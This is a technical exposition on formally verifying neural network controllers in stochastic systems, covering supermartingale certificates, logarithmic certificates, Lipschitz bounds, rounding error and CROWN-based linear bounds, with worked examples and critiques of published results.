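Chatterjee and colleagues define the weight of a cell as its volume, but the formula as printed can fail to give an upper bound. In the running example, each of ten cells has volume 0.02, and the ten suprema at x = 0.2 add up to 1.1, so the formula gives 0.022, although the true expected value is 0.1. Each weight should instead be the probability that the noise falls in the cell. This probability equals the cell's volume when the noise is uniform on a unit cube. Volumes also give a valid upper bound for nonnegative V if the noise density never exceeds 1, but uniform noise on [−0.1, 0.1] has density 5.

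Even with probabilities as weights, the formula needs V to be nonnegative. Raising a weight from P(ω ∈ Cᵢ) to m increases the term if the supremum is positive and decreases it if the supremum is negative. Suppose we use V(x) = |x| − 1 in the running example, which falls exactly as fast as |x|. At x = 0.2 the true expected value is −0.9. Splitting the noise at 0.05 gives a left cell with probability 0.75 and supremum −0.85, and a right cell with probability 0.25 and supremum −0.8. The individual weights give a valid bound of −0.8375. Using 0.75 for both cells gives −1.2375, which is below the true value, so the check would compute a fall of 0.4375 when the true fall is 0.1.

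This problem affects the algorithm of Lechner and colleagues, which allows V to be negative during the check and adds the constant that makes it nonnegative only afterwards, too late for this bound. Chatterjee and colleagues avoid the problem by ending the certificate network with a softplus function, log(1 + eᶻ), whose output is always positive.

The single-weight formula is valid because V is nonnegative, but it is not tight. The benchmarks of Badings and colleagues use triangular noise, with density 1 − |ω| on [−1, 1]. With two axes and 12 cells of equal width per axis, the most likely cell has probability 0.0233, so the 144 cells have a total weight of 3.36. If V is near 1 at all next states, the bound is near 3.36, and V would have to fall by about 70% in one step to satisfy the decrease condition. Finer cells loosen the bound further, because the total weight approaches 4. Since the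 bounds that Lechner and colleagues measured did converge, presumably either their cells were equally likely, which makes the two formulas identical, or their code used individual probabilities.

When the verifier uses individual probabilities, as in the version of Badings and colleagues, V can take either sign as long as the probabilities are exact. If the verifier has only upper bounds on them, V must again be nonnegative.

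### What the verifier must know about the noise

Both formulas use the probability of every cell, which the verifier computes from the known distribution of ω. Because the components of ω are independent, the probability of a box is a product of one-dimensional probabilities. Each of these is the difference between two values of a cumulative distribution function (cdf), which gives the probability that a variable is at or below a given value. Chatterjee and colleagues note that the method also applies without independence if the noise is bounded, but the verifier then has to integrate a joint density over each cell. Correlated Gaussian noise doesn't require this integration because it is a linear transformation of independent Gaussian noise, and the transformation can become part of f.

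If the true probability of every noise event differs from the assumed one by at most δ, the expected value of V changes by at most δ times the range of V over the possible next states. In the running example at |x| = 0.2, this range is 0.2 and the expected fall is 0.1, so V still falls in expectation for any δ below 0.5, provided the true noise also stays within [−0.1, 0.1]. The same δ can change the expected value more when the certificate is steeper, because V then varies more over the possible next states.

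### Unbounded noise

Gaussian noise has unbounded support, so finitely many bounded cells cannot cover it. Lechner et al. and Chatterjee et al. both handle this with the probability integral transform. If a noise component ω has a continuous, strictly increasing cdf G, then v = G(ω) is uniform on [0, 1], and ω = G⁻¹(v). The verifier applies this substitution to every noise component, replacing the dynamics f(x, u, ω) with f(x, u, G⁻¹(v)), and divides the unit cube into cells, where cells of equal volume are equally likely.

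The new dynamics are not Lipschitz in v. For a standard Gaussian, the slope of G⁻¹ is about 2.5 at v = 0.5 and about 300 at v = 0.999, and it grows without limit as v approaches 1. This violates the assumption, taken literally, that f is Lipschitz continuous in all its inputs. The grid argument still holds because it compares the next states from x and x̃ under the same noise value, so it needs a Lipschitz constant only in the state and the action, as Badings and colleagues explain in an appendix. The transform does not change that constant.

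Noise that multiplies the state is harder to handle. In x' = x + xω with Gaussian ω, the sensitivity of x' to x grows with |ω|, so no single Lipschitz constant holds for every ω, with or without the transform. A verifier could instead average the Lipschitz constants over ω, since the grid argument only bounds an average.

The outermost cells are a bigger problem than the missing Lipschitz constant. A cell of v that touches 0 or 1 corresponds to an infinite range of ω, because the transform moves the unbounded range into f without removing it. If the noise is added to the state and V grows without limit, as |x| does, IBP returns an infinite upper bound for that cell, which makes the whole sum infinite. The bound is finite if V is bounded above, or if the dynamics keep the state within a bounded set and the interval version of f accounts for this. The RSM and RASM theorems assume that the state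 stays in such a set. For a RASM, the verifier can also cap V at 1/(1 − ρ) without breaking the decrease condition.

A finite bound can still be too loose for the check to pass. If the running example has Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.03 and the next state is clipped to [−1, 1], the true expected decrease in V at |x| = 0.2 is still almost exactly 0.1. With n equally likely cells, each of the two outermost cells contributes 1/n to the bound on the expected next value of V, because V reaches 1 at the ends of the state space. For n = 10 the bound is 0.28, which exceeds V(0.2) = 0.2, so the check fails. The bound falls to about 0.193 with 20 cells and 0.119 with 100.

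Twelve cells with unequal probabilities give a tighter bound than 100 equally likely ones. Ten of them divide the range from −0.12 to 0.12, four standard deviations on either side of zero, into equal widths, and the other two cover the tails. The tails have a total probability of 0.00006, so they contribute almost nothing even at V = 1. The inner cells add an error of 0.012, half their width, so the bound is about 0.112. Each cell needs its own weight, because the largest cell probability is 0.29.

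For a RASM with ρ = 0.9999, V can reach 10,000, and the tails beyond four standard deviations would add as much as 0.63 to the bound on the expected value. Moving the cutoff to six standard deviations reduces this to 0.00002, but requires somewhat wider inner cells or a few more of them.

### How the number of cells grows

With n intervals per axis and p noise components, the verifier needs nᵖ cells at each grid state. Badings and colleagues use 12² = 144 cells for most of their two-dimensional benchmarks and 24² = 576 for a collision-avoidance task with relatively more noise. For a system with three noise components, they use six intervals per axis, or 216 cells. Twelve intervals per axis with six noise components would require almost three million cells.

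If n is fixed, the error also grows with the number of noise components p, because each axis adds its own error. If every component contributes an error of 0.1/n, as in the running example, then keeping the total at 0.01 requires 10p intervals per axis, which gives 10 cells for one component, 400 for two and 27,000 for three.

The number of noise cells depends on the dimension of the noise, which can be smaller than that of the state. The four-dimensional drone benchmark of Badings and colleagues has noise on only two of its state variables, so it needs no more noise cells than a planar system.

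The number of interval evaluations of V is the number of grid states times the number of noise cells. In the linear benchmark, the state space is a square with sides of length 3, so a grid over the whole square at the initial mesh size of 0.01 has 90,000 points. With 144 noise cells for each point, that makes about 13 million evaluations.

At first, the state grid causes most of the lost margin in this benchmark. The noise moves the two state variables by at most 0.01 and 0.005, so two next states from the same noise cell are at most 0.0025 apart in the 1-norm. The noise cells therefore reduce the margin by at most 0.0025 · L_V, apart from the slack in IBP. With the Lipschitz constants that Badings and colleagues report for the dynamics and a trained controller, the state grid reduces it by about 0.034 · L_V at τ = 0.01. Once the verifier refines the grid to τ = 0.001, the two losses are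 similar, and refining the state grid further helps little unless the noise cells shrink too.

A simple calculation shows where the best balance lies on a uniform grid. Suppose that with one noise cell the error is c times the available margin. Then n intervals per axis leave a fraction 1 − c/n of the margin, and the largest allowed τ shrinks by the same factor. With d state dimensions and p noise components, the total work is proportional to

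nᵖ / (1 − c/n)ᵈ,

which is smallest at n = c(1 + d/p). In the running example c, d and p are all 1, so two noise cells minimise the work, although ten allow a mesh almost twice as coarse. Extra noise cells pay off when the noise is large relative to the margin, or when the state has many more dimensions than the noise.

### Bounds on the whole output distribution

Another line of research bounds the entire distribution of a network's output when its input is random. *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* computes output probabilities exactly for ReLU networks and piecewise polynomial input densities, as described earlier. The triangular noise in the benchmarks above has such a density. For other activation functions, such as tanh, the paper encloses the network between two ReLU networks and the input density between two simpler functions. This gives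 guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the output's cdf, and both converge to the true cdf as the pieces get smaller.

The paper does not derive bounds on the expected value, but they follow in one line. If the output Y lies between a and b and has cdf F, then

E[Y] = b − ∫ F(y) dy, with the integral from a to b.

Replacing F with its guaranteed lower bound gives an upper bound on E[Y], which the verifier needs. IBP supplies a and b. The gap between the upper and lower bounds on E[Y] is (b − a) times the average gap between the two cdf bounds. In the paper's experiment on a diabetes dataset, which used a network with hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 units and one noisy input, the average gap between the cdf bounds was 0.013, so the expected value would be known to within 1.3% of the output range. Across all experiments, this average gap ranged from less than 0.0001 to 0.076. The bounds were often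 more precise than sampling. On two other datasets, estimates from 100 million samples fell outside the bounds at between 300 and 1,300 of 8,000 points on average.

To use this for a certificate, the verifier would treat ω as the network's input and V(f(x̃, π(x̃), ω)) as its output. If the noise is additive, this composition is the network V with a slightly different first layer. If the noise enters f nonlinearly, the verifier would also need ReLU bounds on f, and if the noise is unbounded, it would need to handle the tails as before.

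The main obstacle to the distribution method is the amount of computation it needs. The worst-case number of regions on which the network is linear grows like the layer width raised to the product of the number of inputs and the number of layers. For three layers of 128 units and two noise inputs, that is 128⁶, or about four trillion. A small range of noise would overlap only a few of these regions, but the verifier would have to find them and integrate over them again at each of perhaps 90,000 grid states. The noise-cell bound needs only 144 fast IBP passes per state. The distribution method therefore looks better suited to the few states where the margin is too thin for noise cells. A compromise that takes less computation is to bound V from above by a linear function of the noise, whose expected value is easy to compute exactly.

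### Rounding

These bounds all assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round the result of nearly every operation. A rounded upper bound can be slightly too low, so a check that requires only a positive margin may pass even when the expected-decrease condition is false.

Rounding error can make a verifier accept the constant certificate V(x) = 1, which proves nothing because it never decreases. Its Lipschitz constant is 0, so K = 0 and the verifier only checks whether the expected value is below 1. With ten equally likely noise cells, it computes the expected value by adding 0.1 ten times. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, adding from left to right gives 0.9999999999999999. The check therefore passes at every state, and the verifier wrongly concludes that any system reaches any target with probability 1. A trained certificate is unlikely to be constant, but the example shows that a strict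 inequality between rounded numbers does not prove the same inequality between the exact ones.

Outward rounding fixes this by rounding every lower end down and every upper end up, so the computed interval always contains the exact one. In the example, the sum can then no longer come out below 1, and the check correctly fails. Processors support directed rounding for individual operations, but the fast matrix routines that neural networks depend on generally round to the nearest floating-point number.

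Verifiers can keep the fast routines by adding an allowance for the worst possible rounding error. For a product Wμ with n terms per entry, the error is at most about n · η · |W||μ|, where η, the relative error of one operation, is 6 × 10⁻⁸ in 32-bit arithmetic and 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ in 64-bit arithmetic. IBP already computes a radius |W|r for each layer. Computing |W|(r + nη|μ|) instead, with a little extra for the rounding of the radius itself, covers the error without another matrix product. This adds little computing time but widens the interval.

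In 32-bit arithmetic, a worst-case allowance for rounding error could use up the entire margin in the decrease condition. Badings and colleagues run their verifier in JAX, a numerical library that uses 32-bit numbers by default, and do not discuss rounding. Their certificates have three hidden layers of 128 units, and the largest Lipschitz constant they list for one is 545. Ignoring biases, the guaranteed bound on the rounding error for a state of 1-norm 1 is then at least about 3 · 128 · 6 × 10⁻⁸ · 545, or 0.012, which is more than the margin of 0.01 that their training aims for. The actual errors are probably far smaller, because rounding errors tend to cancel, so this is not evidence that any of their certificates is wrong.

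In 64-bit arithmetic the same allowance is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, which is negligible, but the consumer graphics card used in the experiments performs 64-bit operations at 1/64 of its 32-bit rate. A verifier could limit the slowdown by first checking all states in 32-bit arithmetic with the allowance, then rechecking only the undecided ones in 64-bit arithmetic.

The inputs to the check need the same care as the interval computation. Cell probabilities come from library cdf functions, and the Lipschitz constants are products of rounded column sums, so both should be rounded up. Rounding up the cell probabilities again requires V to be nonnegative.

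Rounding also affects the deployed controller. The proof covers the exact function π, but the hardware computes a slightly different action, and the difference may depend on the processor and the order of additions. If the computed action is always within δ of π(x) in the 1-norm, the expected value of V rises by at most L_V · L_f · δ. A verifier can add this term to τK so that the proof also covers the deployed controller.

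## Logarithmic certificates and tighter Lipschitz constants

The Lipschitz constant L_V of the certificate is a factor of K in the grid condition, so a steep certificate needs a fine grid. For a plain RASM, L_V has to be almost 20,000 when ρ = 0.9999 and the initial and unsafe sets are a distance d = 0.5 apart.

The running example has this distance if the initial states are |x| ≤ 0.4 and the unsafe states are |x| ≥ 0.9. Then K = 2.5 · L_V, which is about 50,000. At an initial state, V is at most 1 and its expected next value is at least 0, so its expected decrease is at most 1 and the check can pass only if τK < 1. The mesh size must therefore be below 0.00002, whichever RASM the learner finds. A uniform grid over the safe states outside the target needs at least 35,000 points, even though the system has only one state variable and the controller only one weight.

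### Taking the logarithm

Badings and colleagues avoid this by training a network to represent the logarithm of a RASM. Their logRASM is a continuous function V, of either sign, such that

- V(x) ≤ 0 at every initial state;
- V(x) ≥ log(1/(1 − ρ)) at every unsafe state;
- log E[exp(V(f(x, π(x), ω)))] ≤ V(x) − ε at every state outside the target where V(x) ≤ log(1/(1 − ρ)), for one fixed ε > 0.

If V is a logRASM, then exp(V) is a RASM. Exponentiating the first two conditions gives the RASM conditions on the initial and unsafe states. The third condition becomes E[exp(V(x'))] ≤ e^(−ε) · exp(V(x)), so exp(V) shrinks in expectation by at least a fixed factor. On a compact state space, V has a minimum v, so the expected decrease in exp(V) is at least e^v · (1 − e^(−ε)), which is positive.

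V only has to climb by log(1/(1 − ρ)), so its Lipschitz constant can be as low as

log(1/(1 − ρ)) / d,

or about 18.4 for ρ = 0.9999 and d = 0.5. Each further nine in ρ multiplies the minimum slope of a RASM by about ten, but adds only 4.6 to that of a logRASM at this distance.

In the running example, V(x) = s · (|x| − 0.4) with s = 2 · log 10,000 ≈ 18.42 attains this minimum. It is 0 at the edge of the initial set and log 10,000 at the edge of the unsafe set, and it satisfies the decrease condition with ε = 1.32. A plain RASM proportional to |x| achieved ρ = 0.56 at best.

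The logarithm also removes the lower bound of zero. A plain RASM starts at 1 or less and can't go below 0, so its expected decreases on the way to the target sum to at most 1. If the system needs 50 steps on average, the guaranteed decrease per step is at most 0.02. A logRASM can keep decreasing below zero for as long as the trajectory lasts. Badings and colleagues trained logRASMs with values between −20 and 75, while a plain RASM for ρ = 0.999999 has to reach a million.

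### A grid condition that scales with the certificate

The grid argument carries over to logRASMs with one extra step. Take a state x in the cell of a grid point x̃, and fix the disturbance ω. As with a plain certificate, Lipschitz continuity gives

V(f(x, π(x), ω)) ≤ V(f(x̃, π(x̃), ω)) + τK, with K = L_V · L_f · (L_π + 1).

Exponentiating turns the added term τK into a factor e^(τK), which is the same for every ω and so comes out of the average. Taking the logarithm turns it back into an added term:

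log E[exp(V(f(x, π(x), ω)))] ≤ log E[exp(V(f(x̃, π(x̃), ω)))] + τK.

The verifier therefore checks that

log E[exp(V(f(x̃, π(x̃), ω)))] < V_LB(x̃) − τK,

where V_LB(x̃) is a lower bound on V over the cell, obtained with IBP. This K lacks the final "+ 1" of the earlier formula because V_LB already accounts for changes in V(x) within the cell. In the running example, the two allowances together come to 46τ, and the margin at the edge of the target is 1.33. A mesh size just below 0.029 is enough, so about 25 grid points replace at least 35,000.

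Part of this gain comes from using a local slope. The slope of exp(V) at a state is exp(V) times the slope of V, so it is small where exp(V) is small. A single global constant for exp(V) must bound the slope even where exp(V) reaches its maximum of 1/(1 − ρ), so it equals K' = K/(1 − ρ). The logarithmic check instead subtracts roughly τK · exp(V), which is proportional to the certificate's value at the state being checked.

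An example from Badings and colleagues has K = 20, τ = 0.001 and ρ = 0.9999, so K' = 200,000. The paper prints K' = 20, which does not fit its results. The plain check on exp(V) subtracts τK' = 200 everywhere, while the logarithmic check multiplies by e^(−0.02), about 0.98.

| exp(V_LB) at the grid point | Plain check: expected next value below | Logarithmic check: expected next value below |
|---|---|---|
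| 1 | −199 (impossible) | 0.98 |
| 100 | −100 (impossible) | 98 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 980 |
| 10,000 | 9,800 | 9,802 |

The two checks nearly agree next to the unsafe states. At the initial states, the plain check needs a mesh size 10,000 times smaller to match the logarithmic one, which means 100 million times as many cells on a two-dimensional uniform grid. Badings and colleagues use the inequality e^(−z) ≥ 1 − z to prove that the logarithmic check is the weaker requirement at every grid point below the threshold.

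The first version of *Learning-Based Verification of Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Policies* (2024) used a local slope in a more limited way. It kept the plain RASM, whose network ends in a softplus function with slope 1 − e^(−V), and multiplied the allowance τK by this slope. Softplus resembles an exponential only where its output V is small, so the reduction shrinks quickly as V grows, from 37% at V = 1 to less than 1% at V = 5.

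### What the logarithm costs

The exponential function is convex, so Jensen's inequality gives

log E[exp(V(x'))] ≥ E[V(x')].

For the same V, the logarithmic decrease condition is therefore stricter than the ordinary one. A remark in the paper incorrectly calls it easier. In the running example, the expected value of V falls by 1.84 at the edge of the target, but the logarithmic fall is only 1.33. When V(x') varies little, the difference is about half the variance of V(x'), so doubling the slope of V roughly quadruples the difference. If V is very steep, the left-hand side is close to the highest value that V(x') can take, and V has to fall on nearly every step, not just on average.

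The hill-climbing robot from the first section, which slips back on a quarter of its 0.01 steps, shows why the certificate needs this strictness. Suppose the robot starts at distance 10 and a cliff lies at distance 10.05, five net slips away. The standard formula for a biased random walk gives a probability of (1/3)⁵ = 1/243 that the robot falls off, so it reaches the goal safely with probability 99.59%.

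Let V = s · (distance − 10). The expected value of V falls for every positive s. If that were enough, scaling V up would "prove" any probability below 1, including false ones. The logarithmic condition instead requires

(3/4) · e^(−0.01s) + (1/4) · e^(0.01s) < 1,

which holds only for s below 100 · log 3, or about 110. At the cliff V can then come as close as we like to log 243, which proves every probability below 99.59%. A plain RASM that is linear in the distance proves only about 0.5%.

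LogRASMs can prove the same probabilities as RASMs. If W is a RASM whose expected value decreases by ε at each step, then wherever W ≤ 1/(1 − ρ), its expected next value is at most 1 − ε(1 − ρ) times its current value, so log W satisfies the logarithmic decrease condition. W may be zero inside the target, which would make its logarithm undefined, but raising all values below ε/2 to ε/2 avoids this and still leaves a decrease of ε/2. The advantage of the logarithm is that its values and slopes are better suited to a neural network and a grid.

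### Weighted norms

A logRASM still needs a bound on its own Lipschitz constant, and the product rule often gives a poor one. Badings and colleagues improve the bound in two steps, and on their two-layer example it falls from 10 to 6 to 4. A network with a single input and the same three bounds is

V(x) = ReLU(4x) + 2 · ReLU(−x).

The network's slope is 4 to the right of zero and −2 to the left, so its true Lipschitz constant is 4. The first layer sends x to (4x, −x) and has constant 4 + 1 = 5 in the 1-norm. The second layer has weights 1 and 2, so its constant is 2. The product of the two layer constants is 10.

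The product rule is too pessimistic here because it multiplies the whole output of the first layer by 2, the larger of the second layer's weights. But the unit that responds most strongly, 4x, has weight 1. Weighted norms keep track of this. Each layer gets a norm Σ wᵢ|xᵢ|, in which wᵢ measures how much unit i matters to the rest of the network. The algorithm works backwards from the output, where every weight is 1. At a layer with matrix A it does the following:

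1. For each input unit j of the layer, compute sⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢ|Aᵢⱼ|.
2. Take the largest sⱼ as the layer's constant.
3. Divide every sⱼ by this constant to get the weights for the layer before.

The new bound is the product of the layers' constants. In the example, s = (1, 2) for the second layer, so its constant is 2 and the hidden units get weights 0.5 and 1. The first layer's constant is then 0.5 · 4 + 1 · 1 = 3, and the bound is 2 · 3 = 6.

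Badings and colleagues prove that no other choice of positive weights gives a smaller bound. Undoing the divisions shows that the bound is the largest column sum of |Aₙ| ⋯ |A₁|, the product of the matrices after each entry is replaced by its absolute value. Each column corresponds to one input, and its sum adds up the products of the absolute weights along every path from that input through the network. In the example, these products are 4 and 2.

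### Averaged activations

Adding up absolute values ignores that paths can work against each other. In the example, one path contributes a slope of 4 and the other −2, so they never add up to 6. To recover some of this cancellation, Badings and colleagues use an idea of Combettes and Pesquet. ReLU is the average of the identity and another function with Lipschitz constant 1:

ReLU(z) = ½z + ½|z|.

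The same works for any activation function whose slope stays between 0 and 1, such as softplus. For the identity half, the two matrices on either side merge into one, and their entries can cancel before anyone takes absolute values. With one hidden layer the bound becomes

½ · (‖A₂A₁‖ + ‖A₂‖ · ‖A₁‖),

with weighted norms throughout. The merged matrix in the example is 4 − 2 = 2, so the bound is ½ · (2 + 6) = 4, which is exact. For the running certificate |x|, both the product rule and weighted norms give 2, and averaging gives the true constant, 1.

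A deeper network has one term for every way of merging or separating its layers, so the number of terms doubles with each hidden layer. The networks in the experiments have three hidden layers and so eight terms. No term can exceed the weighted-norm bound, so the average of the terms is never worse than that bound.

A simpler change reduces the part of K that comes from the dynamics. Badings and colleagues replace L_f · (L_π + 1) with L_fx + L_fu · L_π, which uses separate constants for changes in the state and in the action. In their collision-avoidance task, L_fx is 3 and L_fu is 0.2. For one trained controller with an L_π bound of 5.25, the old formula gives 18.75 and the new one gives 4.05. They use the new formula in every verifier they test, including the baseline, so their comparisons do not measure its effect.

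### Comparison with LipBaB

If computing time did not matter, the verifier could use the exact Lipschitz constant. A ReLU network is linear on each of finitely many regions, and its Lipschitz constant is the largest norm of the slope matrix over these regions. *LipBaB* (Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan, 2021) searches the regions by branch and bound, bounding whole groups of them at once. For a given set of inputs, it finds which ReLU units are certainly on, certainly off or undecided. An undecided unit has a slope between 0 and 1, and interval arithmetic turns this into an upper bound on the slope of the whole network. If the bound is too loose, the algorithm splits the set where an undecided unit switches, and repeats. It can stop at any time with a valid upper bound, and given enough time it finds the exact constant.

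Badings and colleagues ran LipBaB for up to ten minutes on the final networks from their two-dimensional experiments. Their method takes 0.2 seconds on its first call, because the code has to compile, and 0.0002 seconds on later calls. LipBaB gives its first bound after 0.5 seconds. This bound is on average 40% higher than theirs, and LipBaB usually needs more than 100 seconds to find a better one.

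After ten minutes, LipBaB's bounds were generally tighter than those from the fast method. For the controllers, the fast bounds were about 1.4 to 2 times as high as LipBaB's. For the pendulum certificate at ρ = 0.999999, the fast bound was 120, while LipBaB bounded the true constant between 67 and 81. However, for the linear system's certificate at ρ = 0.8, LipBaB's bound was still 57 after ten minutes, while the fast bound was 39.

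On the pendulum, LipBaB's two constants would cut K by nearly half, so a uniform two-dimensional grid would need about a quarter as many cells. But a verifier iteration takes only about 20 seconds, and the learner changes both networks between iterations, so LipBaB would have to recompute the constants each time. This would take longer than even a perfect bound could save. With more state dimensions, LipBaB could save more time than it takes, because the number of cells grows with a higher power of K.

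*ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) extends LipBaB from ReLU networks to all continuous piecewise linear networks, including those with activation functions that sort their inputs. These activations interest researchers because ReLU networks with a limit on each layer's Lipschitz constant cannot approximate some functions. The worst-case running time is still exponential. *ExLipBaB* also starts its search with a lower bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, found by computing the slope at a few random points. A certificate verifier could compute the same kind of bound to estimate how much a slower method might tighten its Lipschitz constant before running that method.

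### Results on two-dimensional systems

The main experiments test four reach-avoid tasks with two state variables: a linear system, the same system with a harder layout of initial and unsafe states, a pendulum, and collision avoidance. Badings and colleagues pretrain a controller for each run, which takes under 30 seconds. The learner then trains the certificate and adjusts the controller, so the proof covers the adjusted controller. They run ten random seeds for each task and each probability from 0.8 to 0.999999, with a 30-minute limit, and count a setting as failed if three or more seeds time out.

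They compare four versions of the verifier, which use the logarithm, the tighter Lipschitz bounds, both or neither. All four refine the grid locally. Each entry below gives the average time at ρ = 0.8 and the highest ρ that the version proved.

| Task | Both | Logarithm only | Lipschitz bounds only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 47 s; 0.999999 | 54 s; 0.999999 | 45 s; 0.9999 | 88 s; 0.999 |
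| Linear system, hard layout | 103 s; 0.999999 | 283 s; 0.99 | failed | failed |
| Pendulum | 77 s; 0.999999 | 226 s; 0.999999 | 108 s; 0.9 | 721 s; 0.8 |
| Collision avoidance | 69 s; 0.999999 | 107 s; 0.999999 | 117 s; 0.99 | 252 s; 0.8 |

The logarithm accounts for most of the gain in probability. On the pendulum, the baseline with neither idea takes 721 seconds at ρ = 0.8 and fails at 0.9. With the logarithm alone, the time barely depends on ρ, at 226 seconds for 0.8 and 218 for 0.999999. The tighter Lipschitz bounds mainly save time, reducing these figures to 77 and 137 seconds when added to the logarithm. They make little difference on the easy linear system, but on the hard layout the logarithm alone reaches at most ρ = 0.99.

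The plain RASM did surprisingly well on the easy linear system, where the version with only the Lipschitz bounds proved ρ = 0.9999 in 545 seconds. A likely reason is that the initial states lie right next to the target, so the region where V must be at most 1 is small. With the constants from the paper, the condition τK < 1 requires at least 18 million cells in that region, which a graphics card can handle. For ρ = 0.999999, the certificate is 100 times steeper and the same region needs 10,000 times as many cells.

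The plain RASM fails on the hard layout even at ρ = 0.8, where the minimum slope is only 10, compared with 4 for a logRASM, so steepness does not explain the failure. The floor at zero may matter more, because the initial states are far from the target, with the unsafe states in between, and a plain RASM has to spread a total fall of 1 over a longer route.

These comparisons change the learner as well as the verifier. A plain RASM uses a different training loss and must learn much larger values. The training loss also contains a τK term, so looser bounds on K distort the training as well as the check. The baseline may also be weaker than the method it represents. Žikelić and colleagues proved bounds above 90% with plain RASMs on similar tasks, using an extra loss term against steep certificates that Badings and colleagues leave out. But the gap between 0.8 and 0.999999 is too large for this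 to explain much of it.

The experiments also do not test the separate effects of weighted norms and averaged activations on logRASMs. The 2024 version of the paper switched them off one at a time, but with plain RASMs. Its full combination proved higher probabilities in less time than the reduced versions, reaching 99.995% on the linear system with a one-hour limit. The code is public as *Experiments for 'Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates'* (2025).

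In the main experiments, pretraining penalised controllers with a high Lipschitz constant. Badings and colleagues also tried controllers from four standard reinforcement learning algorithms without this penalty, all at ρ = 0.999999. Most passed, but no single setting of the certificate's training loss worked for every task. One setting failed for 5 of the 12 pendulum controllers. Another worked for all 12, but failed on the hard layout and on collision avoidance for the controllers that two of the algorithms trained for a million steps.

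## Replacing Lipschitz constants with linear bounds

The grid check assumes that, between grid points, V(x) falls at its maximum rate while the expected next value rises at its maximum rate. In the running example, when x grows by 0.1 outside the target, V(x) also grows by 0.1 and the expected next value grows by only 0.05. The condition gets easier to satisfy, but the check still subtracts 2.5 times the distance because a Lipschitz constant limits only the size of a change. Linear bounds also account for its direction. Mathiesen and colleagues use them to verify stochastic barrier functions, and the same calculation works for ranking and reach-avoid supermartingales.

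### Enclosing a network between two linear functions

A linear relaxation of a network on a box of inputs is a pair of linear functions that bound the network from below and above everywhere on the box. Mathiesen and colleagues compute it with CROWN, a 2018 method that *Safety verification of discrete-time stochastic systems* (Mathiesen, 2026) describes as state of the art for neural networks.

CROWN starts from a single ReLU unit whose input z lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, the output is exactly z, and if u ≤ 0, it is exactly 0. Otherwise the unit can switch, and two lines enclose it:

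αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU curve. The lower line may have any slope α between 0 and 1. A common choice is α = 1 if u > −l and α = 0 otherwise.

To get an upper bound on the whole network, CROWN works backwards from the output:

1. Write the output as a linear function of the last hidden layer's units.
2. Replace each unit by its upper line if its coefficient is positive, and by its lower line if its coefficient is negative.
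3. Substitute the weights and biases that produce the units' inputs. This step is exact.
4. Repeat until only the inputs remain.

For a lower bound, the two lines swap roles. On the box [−0.1, 0.3], IBP gave an upper bound of 0.4 for V(x) = |x|. CROWN replaces ReLU(x) by 0.75x + 0.075 and ReLU(−x) by −0.25x + 0.075. Their sum is 0.5x + 0.15, which is at most 0.3, the true maximum of V. CROWN's lower bound is worse than IBP's here. With the slopes above, it is the line x, which goes down to −0.1, while IBP gives the exact minimum of 0. A verifier can compute both bounds and keep the better one.

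In a closed loop, the backward pass continues past the certificate's input, through the dynamics and the controller, until the bound depends only on x and ω. In the running example, this gives x + u as exactly 0.5x, without the widening that IBP caused. Nonlinear dynamics need their own linear bounds. For smooth functions, Mathiesen describes an alternative that uses a first-order Taylor expansion plus a box that contains the error.

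CROWN also needs the interval [l, u] for every ReLU unit. A separate backward pass from each unit gives a tight interval. A forward version, which propagates linear bounds from the input to the output, takes less computation, but Mathiesen notes that it gives looser results even with the same bounding lines. IBP is the forward version with every slope set to zero.

### Integrating the bound exactly

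The verifier divides the states into boxes and the noise into cells. For a state box q and a noise cell r, CROWN gives coefficients such that

V(f(x, π(x), ω)) ≤ aᵣ·x + cᵣ·ω + bᵣ for all x in q and ω in r.

The average of a linear function is easy to compute. Let pᵣ be the probability that ω falls in r, and let mᵣ be the partial mean, the integral of ω times its density over r. Adding up the cells gives

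E[V(f(x, π(x), ω))] ≤ Σᵣ [pᵣ(aᵣ·x + bᵣ) + cᵣ·mᵣ] for all x in q.

Mathiesen and colleagues note that both quantities have closed forms for common distributions. For a Gaussian with mean zero, standard deviation σ and density φ, the partial mean over [s, t] is σ²(φ(s) − φ(t)). The earlier bound with noise cells and IBP used only the probabilities and assumed that V takes its highest value throughout each cell.

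CROWN also gives a linear lower bound on V(x) over q. Subtracting it from the bound on the expected value leaves a linear function of x, which reaches its maximum at a corner of the box. For a barrier function, β must be at least the largest of these maxima over the boxes covering the safe set. For a ranking supermartingale, every maximum outside the target must be at most −ε. No Lipschitz constant is needed because the bound holds at every state in the box.

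In the running example, take the single state box [0.2, 1] and the single noise cell [−0.1, 0.1]. The next state 0.5x + w lies in [0, 0.6], so ReLU(x') is always on and ReLU(−x') always off. CROWN's upper bound on V(x') is therefore exactly 0.5x + w. The noise has mean zero, so the bound on the expected value is 0.5x. V(x) is exactly x on this box, and the difference is

0.5x − x = −0.5x, which is at most −0.1.

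This proves the full true decrease of 0.1. A second box, [−1, −0.2], covers the other side. With ten noise cells, the grid check needs a mesh size below 0.036, or at least 12 grid points per side, to prove any decrease in V.

The order of the last two steps matters, because taking the maximum of 0.5x and the minimum of x separately gives 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and the check fails. The tightness of the intervals also matters. IBP would only show that x' lies in [−0.4, 1]. Both ReLU units could then switch, and the final bound would allow V to rise by 0.41.

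The example is easy because the controller and the dynamics are linear everywhere, and V is linear both on the state box and on the next states that the system can reach from it. With the smaller target |x| ≤ 0.1, V is no longer linear on those next states, because the next state from x = 0.1 can be negative and |x'| then has a kink inside the box. The true expected decrease is at least 0.0375, but the bound for a single box [0.1, 1] with one noise cell allows a rise of 0.035. Splitting helps because the bound is loose only on pieces that contain the kink. Splitting the box at 0.2 proves the decrease above 0.2, but on [0.1, 0.2] the bound still allows a rise of 0.01. Splitting the noise at zero as well proves a decrease of 0.017 there.

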